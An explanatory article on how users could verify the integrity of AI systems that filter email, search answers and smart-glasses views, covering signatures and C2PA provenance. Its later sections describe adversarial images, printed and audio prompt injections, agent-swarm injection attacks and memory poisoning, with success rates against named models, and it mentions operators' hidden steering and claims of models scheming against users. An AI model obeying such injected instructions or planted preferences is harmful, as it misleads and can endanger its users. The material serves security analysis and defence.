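# Integrity guarantees for AI systems that filter a user's perception of reality

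## What these systems do and what an integrity guarantee must show

A perception filter is an AI system that selects, summarises, alters or overlays what a person perceives of the world or of incoming information. Examples include smart glasses that label a building, an assistant that reduces a morning's email to a short list, and a search engine that answers with a paragraph instead of links. An integrity guarantee for such a system is evidence that nobody has tampered with the filter and that it does not secretly serve someone else's interests. The user, or someone the user trusts, must be able to check this evidence. Engineers have long been able to show that a file or program is unchanged, but a filter's integrity is harder to show because its job is to change and omit information, and the user normally sees only the result.

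A filter can misrepresent its sources by adding something they do not contain (insertion), changing something in them (alteration), or leaving something out (omission).

### Filters already in use

The filter with the widest reach is probably Google's AI Overview, the machine-written answer at the top of many search pages. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of medical answers, reports that it is the first result Google's 2.5 billion monthly users see. Google's separate AI Mode, which works more like a chatbot, is used much less. It accounted for 6.8% of searches in one analytics firm's October data, according to Goodwin's *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* (2026).

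How faithful are the Overviews to their sources? Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending US queries over 40 days in spring 2026. An Overview appeared for 13.7% of them, and for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. The researchers split the answers into 98,020 separate claims and compared each claim with the pages that the Overview cited for it. About 11% lacked support. In most of those cases no cited page mentioned the claim at all, and 2.7% of all claims contradicted a cited page. The crawler skipped social media and video pages, so the true figure could be as low as about 5.3%. (Xu and colleagues label the largest group "omitted", meaning absent from the source. In the terms used here those are insertions.)

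Omissions are harder to count. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,508 real queries about baby care and pregnancy and found that the vast majority of the Overviews lacked basic medical safeguards. A missing warning is an omission, though, only if the sources contained one. The audit also found that when an Overview appeared on the same page as a featured snippet, a passage that Google lifts from a website, the two were inconsistent in 33% of cases. Readers who notice such an inconsistency have a hint that something is wrong, but a missing warning gives no hint to readers who don't already know what it should have been.

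People rarely open the sources cited in an AI Overview to compare them with the summary. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, followed the browsing of 900 US adults through March 2025. People clicked a cited source in about 1% of visits to pages with an Overview. They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an Overview. The data are observational, so they can't show that Overviews caused this difference, but that doesn't affect the finding that people rarely opened the cited sources.

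Email is going the same way. Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, a product announcement from January 2026, describes an AI Inbox that "filters out the clutter". It identifies important senders using signals such as whom the user emails often, who is in their contacts list, and what relationships the software can infer from messages. *More Gmail users can now use Gemini to skim through work emails* (Mehta, 2026) reported that, as of October 2026, AI Inbox was still open only to English-speaking users in the US, and that personal accounts needed a paid AI subscription. AI summaries of long email threads are free.

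AI glasses are selling fast, but most do not alter what the wearer sees. Shipments rose 263% year over year in the first half of 2026, and 96% of the units had no display, according to market figures reported in *The smart glasses market has more than doubled in the last year* (Horne, 2026). An assistant in glasses without a display does any filtering by voice. Glasses that overlay images on the wearer's view also exist, and Snap's pair costs $2,195, according to *Snap SPECS work, play, and 'anticipate' what you need* (Diaz, 2026). Systems that erase real objects from sight are still mostly prototypes, though the idea is thirty years old.

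### From mediated reality to personal AI

Most early work on augmented reality aimed to add virtual objects to the real world. Mann (1996), in *Wearable, Tetherless, Computer-Mediated Reality*, also wanted to remove and alter real ones. His apparatus sent everything through a camera, a body-worn computer and a head-mounted display, so that real and virtual objects reached the eye through the same medium. He tried versions of it while riding the bus and shopping. One suggested use was to remove colour from the user's view of the real world so that coloured virtual objects would stand out. His 1999 Linux Journal article, *Mediated Reality*, described the same ability to augment, diminish or otherwise alter perception. Engineers still use that name for the field, and IEEE's *Mediated Reality* defines it broadly enough to cover any information that a computer adds, removes, filters or transforms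 before it reaches the user.

Removing things from a user's view is called diminished reality. In a demonstration from *Beyond the 1D Reality-Virtuality Continuum* (2026), software removes the clutter around a robotic lizard and fills the gaps with plausible background. Grimm (2025) reported in *Engineer creates ad-block for the real world with augmented reality glasses* that the Belgian programmer Stijn Spanhove built an app for Snap's glasses that finds and blocks advertisements in the street. In that app, a person has decided in advance what kind of thing should be removed.

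Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FocusAdapt*, give a model more of that choice. They first had 24 people tidy a room and assemble blocks with different amounts of clutter around them. Removing only the objects that had drawn the most gaze lowered reported mental demand, shortened completion times, and reduced cognitive load as effectively as removing everything irrelevant. Participants also wanted to keep some irrelevant objects, as landmarks or because they mattered personally. The resulting prototype predicts how much attention each object will attract and how relevant it is to the task, then erases objects whose predicted attention is above one threshold and whose relevance is below another. The heavy computation ran in advance, so this isn't yet a product. The rule would mark a bright warning sign for removal if it had nothing to do with the task, because warning signs are made to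 catch the eye.

Security writer Daniel Miessler extended the idea of filtering from eyesight to information in general. In *Our Personal AI Assistants Will Soon be Our Interfaces to the World* (2023), he predicted that personal AIs would choose the news, books, music and events that reach their owners and so become "filter layers between ourselves and reality". Marketers and propagandists would then target the AI, because they would have to get past it to reach its owner. He concluded that whoever controls a person's AI will largely control the person. This forecast has no data behind it and probably goes too far, since someone with a compromised assistant still learns things from other sources, such as neighbours and shop windows. But it is hard to dispute the weaker claim that whoever controls the filter controls whatever the person would have learned only through it.

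In *Guardian Angels*, the essayist Gwern Branwen (2026) proposes such a filter to protect people. It would be a personal AI trained on one user's writings and preferences, and one of its jobs would be to screen all incoming messages for scams and coordinated fakery. The idea came partly from Branwen's great-aunt, who no longer trusted herself with phone scams and had her daughter screen everything. Branwen expects to need the same help within a few years, and doubts that commercial chatbots can give it, because they are "aligned with their owners".

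The story also shows that even a loyal screener can turn away a real relative with a genuine request. The great-aunt had no way of knowing about the call. Branwen argues that a guardian angel is trustworthy because it is, by definition, allied with its user. But the user still has to decide whether a particular system fits that definition. Branwen adds some mechanisms to help with this, including an append-only log and servers whose software the user can check remotely.

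### One morning's mail

Suppose 40 messages arrive for a user one morning, and the assistant shows six and withholds the other 34. One of the withheld messages is a manufacturer's recall notice telling owners to stop using a pressure cooker because its lid can blow off. The user owns that cooker, and the receipt is in the same mailbox.

Write the filter as a function:

V = F(S, P, u)

S stands for the sources, here the 40 messages. P is the filtering policy, the rules and preferences that should determine what the user gets. The user's context is u, which includes the contacts list and the receipt. F is the software and model that do the filtering, and V is what the user gets, here six messages. Suppose P requires the assistant to show safety notices about products the user owns, bills due within three days and anything from a person in the contacts list, and to hold back the rest. Then V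 should contain the recall notice, but it doesn't.

A user who wants to rely on V needs four things to be true:

- **Authentic sources.** Every item in S came from where it appears to come from, unaltered.
- **Intended software.** The F that ran is the program and model that the operator, meaning the company or person who runs the filter, has said it runs.
- **Compliant output.** Every item in V is one that P allows, in a form that P allows.
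- **Completeness.** Every item that P requires is in V. If R(S, P, u) is the set of required items, then R(S, P, u) ⊆ V.

The last two are separate because they need different evidence, although leaving out a required message also breaches the policy. The user can test the six messages for compliance with only those messages, the policy and their own context. Testing for completeness requires somebody to examine the other 34, which the filter is meant to spare the user from reading.

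None of the four follows from the other three. In each row below exactly one of them fails.

| What happens that morning | Authentic sources | Intended software | Compliant output | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A scammer forges a second recall notice with a malicious link, and the assistant shows it alongside everything required | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Someone has swapped the model, but today the replacement picks just what the policy requires | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
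| The assistant shows everything required, plus an advertisement that the policy excludes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The assistant mistakes the real recall notice for advertising and withholds it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A good record is only weak evidence that a model hasn't been swapped, because a replacement can behave well in ordinary use and misbehave only on the one message its maker cares about.

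Completeness also covers only the items that reach the system. If somebody deletes the recall notice at the mail server, the assistant receives 39 messages, handles all of them properly and passes the test. Both compliance and completeness need a policy, P, that is public and fairly exact. An outsider can't tell from Google's signals for spotting important senders whether a recall notice should have appeared. For Overviews, as Xu and colleagues point out, Google doesn't publish the criteria that decide when one appears. Unless P is stated, nobody outside the company can call an output wrong. Even then, all four properties can hold while the filter erases the warning sign, if P is bad. Whether people should have legal rights over what reaches their senses is a separate argument.

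These properties overlap with existing security concepts. *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity*, a 2025 essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's site, defines integrity as a guarantee against unauthorised changes to data, with every transformation open to verification. It distinguishes the integrity of inputs, processing, storage and context, where context means that information flows only where people would expect. Input integrity is close to authentic sources, and processing integrity covers much of intended software and compliant output. The essay has no separate category for completeness. Treating filtering as a transformation that someone must verify could cover it, but it would be easy to miss because an assistant can withhold information without changing any data, as the one that withheld the recall notice did.

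### Who might interfere

The user sees six messages and no recall notice. The omission could be a model error or the work of any of four adversaries, who have very different access.

Outsiders can write only to S. They can send forged messages or use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content a model reads so that the model follows them as if its user had given them. A newsletter among the 40 might contain invisible text telling the assistant to file anything about pressure cookers under promotions. Attackers have planted such instructions in emails, documents and websites since 2023, according to the list of integrity failures in *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity*.

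Other apps and suppliers have access to the device or the software itself. An app with the right permissions might read or change u, or draw over V after the assistant has finished. A supplier can access F. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, Russian hackers got into the process that a software company used to package its product. The company then delivered the malicious code to 18,000 customers, who installed it, and the hack went undetected for 14 months.

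The operator can change everything: the model, its instructions, the policy and the record of what happened. This control is the main route to hidden steering, which is influence on the output that serves someone other than the user and is not disclosed to the user. In the cooker example, the manufacturer might be a large advertiser. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) warns that agents controlled by a platform will favour content and notifications that suit the platform. Its hypothetical example is a future Amazon assistant that puts Amazon's own services and sponsored products first, which Amazon could build without any security breach.

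Blake Barnes, who runs product for Gmail, told Fortune (2026) that trust takes many years to earn and "can be lost very quickly". The risk of losing trust gives operators a real incentive to prevent failures that users would notice, such as an AI agent deleting their inbox, but a much weaker incentive to avoid withholding a message that the user never learns about.

Finally, if training gave the model an aim that nobody intended, it might suppress certain messages while the operator honestly believes that it follows the policy. Proof that the intended software ran would be accurate but wouldn't help. Branwen claims that language models already scheme against or betray their users in jobs as narrow as editing files, and takes this as a reason not to trust them with larger ones.

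### Hashes and digital signatures

Nearly every technical defence against these adversaries uses two tools from cryptography.

A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if any part of the data changes. A hash function takes an input of any length, from a one-line email to a model of many gigabytes, and returns an output of fixed length. The widely used function SHA-256 returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Its hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while its hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3 and differs just as much in the rest. Anyone can repeat the calculation and get the same answer.

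A hash function has unlimited possible inputs but a limited number of outputs, so some inputs must share a hash. Its security depends on nobody being able to find two that do, or to build a new input that matches a given hash. Decades of failed attempts can support the assumption that this is infeasible, but cannot prove it.

A hash by itself shows only that two things match. If an attacker can replace both the recall notice and the hash beside it, the two will still match, so something has to tie the hash to a sender.

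A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for given data and that anyone can check. The sender creates two linked numbers, a secret key and a public key, and publishes only the public key. To sign a message, the sender computes its hash and combines it with the secret key. To check the signature, the recipient computes a new hash from the message received and uses it with the public key.

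In a toy version of the RSA scheme, suppose the public key is the pair (33, 3), the secret key is 7, and the hash of the recall notice is 4. The manufacturer raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. The user's software raises 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the hash, so the signature is valid. If someone had changed "stop using" to "keep using" on the way, the message would have a different hash, say 5, and the check would fail.

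To forge a signature for the altered notice, the attacker needs the private key, 7. Anyone who can factor 33 into 3 × 11 can work it out. Real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits. Nobody is publicly known to be able to factor them, although a large enough quantum computer could. Real schemes also process the hash further before signing, to block shortcuts that work on the toy version.

A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed exactly this data. The user still has to know that the key belongs to the manufacturer and that nobody has stolen it, and even then the signed statement may be false. An operator can also sign the hash of its model, which commits the operator to a particular file but doesn't show whether that file was used to process a given email.

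A more basic problem for the user with the pressure cooker is that signatures on individual messages don't reveal whether others were withheld. All 40 messages could carry valid signatures, and the assistant could verify every one before withholding 34. The six it delivered would pass the same checks as if only those six had arrived.

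## Signed records of where content came from

Provenance is a verifiable record of where content came from and what edits it went through. Of the four properties a user needs, provenance mainly supports authentic sources. Photo files have long carried a date, a location and a camera model, but anyone can change these with free software. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) calls such data "non-secure provenance" and reserves "secure provenance" for records that a cryptographic signature protects.

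The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes Content Credentials, the main standard for secure provenance. Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded C2PA in February 2021, according to its news page.

### How a Content Credential works

C2PA (2026) describes how these records work in version 2.3 of its *C2PA Technical Specification*. Version 2.4 is already out, and C2PA's July guide, *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026), describes the same basic structure under that version.

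Suppose a newspaper photographer takes a picture. The camera writes statements about it, called assertions: when it was taken, on what device, and that it came from a lens and not from an AI model. The camera also hashes the image file and stores the hash as another assertion, the "hard binding". The hash has to skip the bytes where the record will be stored, and it can skip other parts of the file too. The camera then lists the hashes of all the assertions in a single document, the claim, and signs the claim with a secret key. The assertions, claim and signature together form a manifest, which is usually stored inside the image file.

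If someone later changes a pixel, the image no longer matches the stored hash. If they replace the stored hash as well, it no longer matches the claim. If they rewrite the claim, the signature check fails.

The reader's software still has to know who owns the key, so the manifest includes a certificate in which a certification authority confirms the owner. C2PA keeps a Trust List of authorities and limits their certificates to products that have passed its Conformance Program, so the key belongs to a product rather than a person. Quinn (2025), in a presentation for the press-standards body IPTC, explained that version 2.0 of the specification removed all references to the identity of people and organisations in January 2024. A separate working group now handles those. A trusted signature on the kitchen picture therefore shows that an approved camera made the file, but not that a particular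 photographer or newspaper vouches for it.

The software that checks all this is a validator, and it can reach three verdicts on a manifest:

- **Well-formed** means that the manifest follows the rules of the format.
- **Valid** means that the signature also matches, the certificate was in date, and the validator has found no revocation.
- **Trusted** means that the certificate also leads back to an authority on the validator's list.

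Validators must include C2PA's list, but they can add others and let users keep a private address book of signers they trust. When a perception filter checks records for its user, the filter's operator will normally choose which lists to add.

### One photograph, from camera to summary

At the newspaper, a picture editor crops the photograph and cuts a second, undamaged cooker out of the frame. The editing program validates the camera's manifest and copies it into the new file. It then adds a second manifest, which lists the original as the new picture's parent, records that the program opened and cropped it, and includes a hash of the cropped image. The program signs this second manifest with its own key, and a hash links the two manifests.

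A reader's software can check both signatures but only one of the image hashes, because the camera hashed the full photograph and the reader has only the crop. The reader has to rely on the editing program's statement that the crop came from that photograph. The newspaper could settle any doubt by releasing the original, which anyone could check against the camera's hash. If one of the manifests includes a thumbnail of the original, the reader can also see roughly what the crop removed. Without a thumbnail, the reader learns that somebody cropped the picture, but not that there was a second cooker.

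Later editors may delete some earlier assertions, such as a location that would put someone in danger. They must list any deletion, and they are not allowed to delete the record of edits or the hard binding.

The newspaper then publishes the picture, and the user asks an assistant for the day's news. The website may break the chain by resizing the picture and discarding the manifest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that screenshots, re-encoding and most upload paths strip credentials. Even if the manifest survives, the assistant turns the picture into a sentence, perhaps "A pressure cooker exploded in a kitchen." The hash covers only the image file, so the sentence is new content with no record of its own.

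Since version 2.3, the standard has let software attach a manifest to plain text, as a string of Unicode characters that don't appear on screen. An assistant that describes a photograph could sign its description and list the photograph as an input. But the link would be looser than the one between a photograph and a cropped copy. It would show only that the assistant's software named the photograph as an input, so a wrong description would pass the same check.

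### Watermarks, fingerprints and durable credentials

Because credentials often get lost in transit, C2PA also defines a "durable" Content Credential. This is an ordinary manifest with a copy in an online repository and a way to find that copy from the picture alone, using an invisible watermark or a fingerprint. An invisible watermark is a pattern that software hides in the pixels, and it can contain a reference number for the manifest. A fingerprint is a set of features computed from the picture. Unlike a hash, it is designed to stay much the same when the picture changes only a little.

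If the newspaper's site halves the width of the photograph, the hash no longer matches, but a good watermark or fingerprint can survive. The reader's browser can then read the watermark, look up the number it contains and retrieve the manifest that the site discarded. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) explains that a manifest can describe an edit precisely but is easily lost, while a watermark carries less information but may survive long enough to lead back to the manifest.

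Because the fingerprint tolerates small changes, it can also match a doctored picture. If someone changes the model number on the cooker's label, which takes a few dozen pixels, the fingerprint may still match, and the browser would then fetch a genuine record for the altered picture. C2PA does not allow these "soft bindings" to replace the hard one, so the browser should present the recovered record as the history of a similar picture. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) describes an attack in which someone deliberately crafts content to match another item's soft binding and inherit its legitimate history. It also mentions an attack in which someone replaces a manifest with one that contains altered assertions. A trust list helps against that only if the attacker can't get an approved product to sign the new manifest.

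A watermark may also conflict with the signed history, for example if it marks a picture as AI-made while the manifest lists it as taken with a camera. The mismatch at least gives a reviewer a reason to investigate.

### The Nikon Z6III and the photographed screen

On August 27, 2025, Nikon (2025) announced firmware for its Z6III camera that added signed credentials under the name Nikon Authenticity Service. Within weeks, the photographer Adam Horshack had made the camera sign pictures it had not taken.

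The weak point was the multiple-exposure mode, which merges several shots into one picture and accepted a raw file from another camera. In his first demonstration, described in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users*, Horshack photographed a screenshot with a second Z6III that had no credentials, and had the first camera sign the result. He then wrote software to pack any digital image into Nikon's raw format. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) shows the result, an exact copy of an AI-generated image of a pug flying an aeroplane, with a signature that validated as a genuine photograph's would.

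Nikon suspended the service, but PetaPixel pointed out that this only stopped new users from installing certificates. Cameras that already had them could keep signing images. Nikon then said it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. Honest owners lost their certificates too, and heise online's *Photo news* reported that other checking sites still accepted forgeries.

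The specification lets a validator skip the online check for revoked certificates, because the query can show an outsider which picture someone is looking at. Under version 2.3, validators still accept a revoked certificate for a picture if a trusted time stamp shows that the signature existed before the revocation. This rule keeps honest photographers' older pictures valid, but it does the same for forgeries signed before anyone noticed the flaw. Pictures without a time stamp, whether honest or forged, fail once a validator looks up the revocation.

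Nikon's flaw was a bug, which firmware can fix, but a simpler attack needs no bug. Someone shows a fake picture on a high-resolution screen and photographs the screen with a trusted camera. The camera did capture that light at that moment, so every assertion it signs is correct. A depth measurement could expose the trick because the screen is flat, unlike most real scenes. The specification has a standard assertion for depth maps, but it is optional, and a depth map would not expose a staged scene.

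### Adoption in 2026

Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera with Content Credentials in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. Adobe includes them in Creative Cloud, and image generators attach them to their output. Google's Pixel 10 phones have signed photographs from their own camera app since 2025. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon joined C2PA's steering committee in 2024, and TikTok joined in July 2026. C2PA has more than 500 members and over 6,000 affiliates, according to the coalition's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026).

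These numbers count organisations, but what matters for a filter is the share of pictures on a person's screen that have a credential. Membership also doesn't oblige a platform to keep the credentials that its users upload. Published measurements of how often credentials survive an upload, or how often people notice them, are hard to find. Probably few people open them, given how rarely users of Google's AI Overviews open the cited sources.

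The trust list is new, since C2PA launched the Conformance Program only in late 2025 (C2PA, 2026). An older interim list froze on January 1, 2026, but C2PA will continue to accept pictures signed under it, checking them against what it calls the legacy trust model. Validators will therefore have to show users two levels of trust for years.

### What a valid credential leaves open

A credential can be valid while its statements are false. C2PA's specification leaves viewers to judge whether the statements are true, using the signer's identity and other signals. A credential also cannot reveal events that nobody recorded, as *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* points out. The specification defines "authenticity" as a set of facts that a validator can confirm nobody has tampered with, which is much narrower than what most people mean by the word. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026)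 argues that promotional material and public statements have sometimes oversold the standard, so policymakers and the public may trust it more than they should.

According to the same critique, even the tamper protection is weak. It covers only the parts of the file that the hash includes, and version 2.2 began to let software leave ordinary metadata, such as the GPS location, out of the hash. Someone could then change the location of the accident in the kitchen picture to another city without breaking the hard binding. C2PA advises software to include this metadata in the hash wherever possible, and a validator will report the extra gaps, but as information rather than as a failure. By the critique's standard, any change to any bit should count as tampering. That would close the gap, but it would also invalidate the record whenever a program handling the file changed a harmless field.

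A missing credential is weak evidence of anything. As long as most content has none, a filter that hid all unsigned pictures would hide most of the real ones. Some people also have good reasons to leave credentials off. In *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026), Masnick retells a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS about a documentary filmmaker who wants to pass footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously. Her editing software asked for her name, email address and country at installation, and might put them in the record. Nobuyoshi Kodera (小寺信良, 2026), writing in Japan's *ITmedia NEWS* about Ukraine's wartime broadcasters, says that people first hoped the standard would expose fakes, but now use it to prove that real footage is real. The standard does this more modest job reasonably well, provided that the camera is sound.

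Credentials on single items can't reveal a withheld item, for the same reason that signatures on the morning's emails couldn't. As a partial exception, the specification lets a publisher sign a whole collection of files with one manifest, and a validator will then reject the collection if the number of files is wrong. For example, a newspaper could sign its 12 front-page stories together, and the collection would fail the check if an assistant passed on only 11. This only works if somebody signs the complete set before the filter gets it, and nobody does that for 40 emails from 40 unrelated senders. It also doesn't work for a summariser, which doesn't pass on the collection.

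### Could a filter sign its own edits?

A filter could keep the same kind of record about itself, and C2PA's July guide already supplies most of the format. In one example, AI removed a tree from a photograph, and the manifest records the position of a 415-by-390-pixel rectangle and what used to be there. Other examples mark an artificial vehicle added to a scene, three AI-written paragraphs in a document, and 14.5 seconds of video in which AI replaced a speaker's face. Software following the guide can also list the prompts, reference images and settings used to produce a result.

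Smart glasses that erase clutter could use signed records to log that they had removed a warning sign, and where and when. An email assistant that shows six of 40 messages could sign its list and name all 40 as inputs, with a hash for each. The user, or someone helping them, could then search the inputs and find that a recall notice had arrived but wasn't shown. Such a record would contain a lot of private information, so it should probably stay on the user's own device.

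The filter writes its own record, so the record can be incomplete. The guide allows software to leave out the regions it changed without invalidating the manifest, and the software doesn't have to name every input. Version 2.3 recommends that software declare whether its list of edits is complete, but that declaration comes from the same software. An assistant could name 39 inputs, leave out the recall notice, and still produce a valid manifest. Detecting the omission would require a separate record of what arrived, kept by someone the operator doesn't control.

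Even so, a signed record would be worth having. Today an operator accused of hiding the notice can say almost anything about what its system did that morning. If the user had a signed list of 39 inputs and the sender's server had a copy of the fortieth message, the operator would have to explain why it signed a false list. This would deter an operator who expects someone to check the record. It wouldn't stop an outsider who has stolen the key, or a model that misjudges the notice and accurately records what it did.

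Glasses would also have to sign their output in real time. Version 2.3 of the standard added live video, in which software signs a stream segment by segment, and a headset could sign its output the same way. But the standard assumes that the recipient's software checks the picture, whereas glasses show it directly to the wearer, who can't check a signature by eye. Another device would have to receive and check the stream. It would also have to warn the wearer through a channel that the glasses can't alter, because deceptive glasses could display a false badge of approval.

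## Attacks carried in images, sound and text

An outsider can change what a filter reports without touching its software, through the images, sound or text it takes in. Signed records don't prevent this. If somebody puts up a poster with instructions for AI models, a camera that hasn't been tampered with will photograph the poster and correctly sign the picture. The user's assistant may then follow the instructions while running exactly the software its operator promised.

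These attacks need much less access than a malicious app that draws on a headset's display, or an operator who steers its own filter.

### Small changes to pixels

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often invisibly to people, so that a model misreads it. Let x be the original picture, y the correct answer, and L the model's error, which is large when the model confidently gives a wrong answer. The attacker looks for a change δ, no larger than some limit ε, that makes the error as large as possible:

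max L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The limit on the size of δ keeps the picture looking much the same. Researchers often measure this size by the largest change to any single colour value. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a limit of 16 lets the attacker raise or lower every value by up to 16.

Small changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose a simple model multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and reports a warning sign if the total is above zero. On a scale from 0 to 1, 16 steps are about 0.063. If the weights have an average size of 0.001, moving every value by 0.063 in the harmful direction lowers the total by 150,528 × 0.001 × 0.063, or about 9.5. A sign that scored 5 now scores about −4.5, so the model doesn't report it. Real models are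 more complicated, so the attacker recalculates the harmful directions after each of many small changes.

If the attacker wants a specific wrong answer, they choose δ to bring the model's internal representation of the altered picture as close as possible to that of a target picture.

Attackers need the model's weights to work out the right directions, but many companies keep them secret. Attackers get round this by computing δ on models with public weights, then giving the altered picture to the target model. This often works because different models learn from similar pictures and captions, and so rely on similar visual features. A change that exploits a quirk of one model won't transfer to others, so attackers optimise δ against several models at once.

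In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) used five public models to alter 1,000 photographs, with a limit of 16 steps. In August 2026 they asked five commercial models to describe each altered photograph in at most 25 words. An attack succeeded if another model, GPT-4o, judged that the description had the same subject as a description of the target picture. Success rates ranged from 55.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 81.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, with 75.6% for Claude Opus 5.

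The better of two earlier attacks had fooled GPT-5.6 Luna only 25% of the time on the same pictures. A low success rate can therefore reflect a weak attack rather than a robust model. However, the models received the altered files directly, without passing through a camera or website that might have spoiled the changes.

### Printed patches and text in a scene

An attacker who can't alter every pixel reaching a stranger's smart glasses can still put a printed patch in the street. The patch is an adversarial example that covers only a small area, where its pattern can be as strong as the printer allows. People can see it, but they may take it for an odd sticker. The attacker optimises the pattern for average success over many simulated distances, angles and lighting conditions, so that it still works as someone walks past. In a 2017 demonstration, researchers at Google put a printed patch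 beside a banana, and an image classifier classified the image as a toaster.

Current models can also read text in images, so an attacker can write down what the model should tell its user. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Devil in the Lens*, printed such instructions, placed them in real indoor scenes and took more than 200 photographs with Meta smart glasses. They then gave the photographs, along with questions a wearer might ask, to 12 vision-language models, which accept both pictures and text.

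In one scenario, a person with a visual impairment asks a model whether the way ahead is safe, and a sheet near the stairs carries a printed instruction to describe the ground as flat. In bright photographs taken from within two metres, the attack worked every time on Qwen3-VL-235B and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 88% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and about 62% of the time on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet. It never worked on Gemini 3 Flash, but that model followed printed instructions to describe a person negatively in 92% of cases, so a model that resists one such attack may still follow another.

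Distance mattered more than lighting or viewing angle. Across tasks, the attacks' success rate against Qwen3-VL-235B fell from 67% at one metre to 29% at 2.5 metres. Li and colleagues also tried writing that the wearer would probably miss, in a foreign language or in fluorescent ink that shows only under ultraviolet light.

These figures are rough. Most of the single-task rates are multiples of about 3.8%, which suggests only 26 trials each. The highest real-world rate in the study's summary is 60%, which conflicts with the rates of 100% in its detailed results. Some of the models, such as GPT-4o, were also old when the study appeared in July 2026.

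### Inaudible and disguised sound

Some audio attacks use ultrasound, which people can't hear but a microphone's electronics can turn into a signal that software recognises as speech. Others hide the signal in an ordinary recording. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) shaped their changes to resemble the echo of a room, so an altered clip sounds as if it were recorded in a more reverberant place.

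Researchers attacked 13 open audio models with clips of about 15 seconds, and tested each clip on 100 user requests that they hadn't used to prepare it. Average success rates ranged from 79% to 96%, depending on the attack's goal. One attack made the model claim that it couldn't hear the recording at all. A filter attacked this way would omit what was in the recording, but the user would at least notice. Altering 15 seconds of a one-minute recording produced this response 97% of the time. In a ten-minute recording, the rate fell to 58%, but altering 30 seconds raised it to 89%.

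The attack by Chen and colleagues required the weights of the target model or a closely related one. They took audio clips that had worked on the public versions of Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal and Mistral's Voxtral Mini, and sent them to the versions that the companies host. The clips triggered unauthorised actions, such as web searches and emails, in 58% and 65% of attempts, respectively. The rate was 41% on the larger Voxtral Small, which has the same audio component as Voxtral Mini but a different language model. The researchers sent the files directly to the models, so their results don't show how well such clips work when a loudspeaker plays them across a room.

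### Prompt injection

The sheet of paper by the stairs is an example of prompt injection, which exploits a general weakness of language models. A model receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and the email it should summarise as one sequence. Training teaches it to prioritise the operator and the user, but a cleverly worded email can sometimes overcome this learned tendency.

By autumn 2026, recent Gemini models and some Claude models fell for fewer than 1% of the attacks that people had written for one large competition. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind then built a stronger attacker, a swarm of 16 AI agents that shared notes on what worked and could make up to 320 attempts on each of 100 scenarios (*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, 2026). In one scenario, the user asks an assistant to book a tutoring session, and text in the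 booking system's reply tries to make the assistant record invented health readings.

Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust of the seven models tested, resisted every attack in 66 of the 100 scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in ten, and three open models (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) in one each. The test conditions favoured the attacker, because a single success in 320 attempts counted as a defeat, the Gemini models ran without the separate defences that normally surround them, and the swarm got detailed feedback after every attempt. A scammer doesn't normally see what an assistant did with an email, but could practise on their own account.

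Kurakin and colleagues measured only whether the model used a tool unrelated to the user's request. They didn't try to make an assistant withhold something. A successful attack of that kind would probably be harder to notice afterwards, because there would be no strange action to find.

### Preferences planted in memory

An ordinary injection stops working when the conversation ends. But many assistants save facts and preferences for later conversations, so an attacker who gets an instruction into this memory can influence answers for months. Security researchers call this memory poisoning.

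Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to promote themselves by planting requests in the memory of users' AI assistants. A web page offers a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the user's own assistant with a request already filled in. The request tells the assistant to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves this, it will later treat the company's wish to be trusted as the user's own preference.

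Over 60 days of checking links in email traffic, Microsoft identified 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. All 31 were real businesses, including some in health and finance and one that sold security products. Free software for making such buttons is easy to find. Microsoft counted attempts and gives no success rate. It reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that several previously reported behaviours in its own Copilot no longer occurred.

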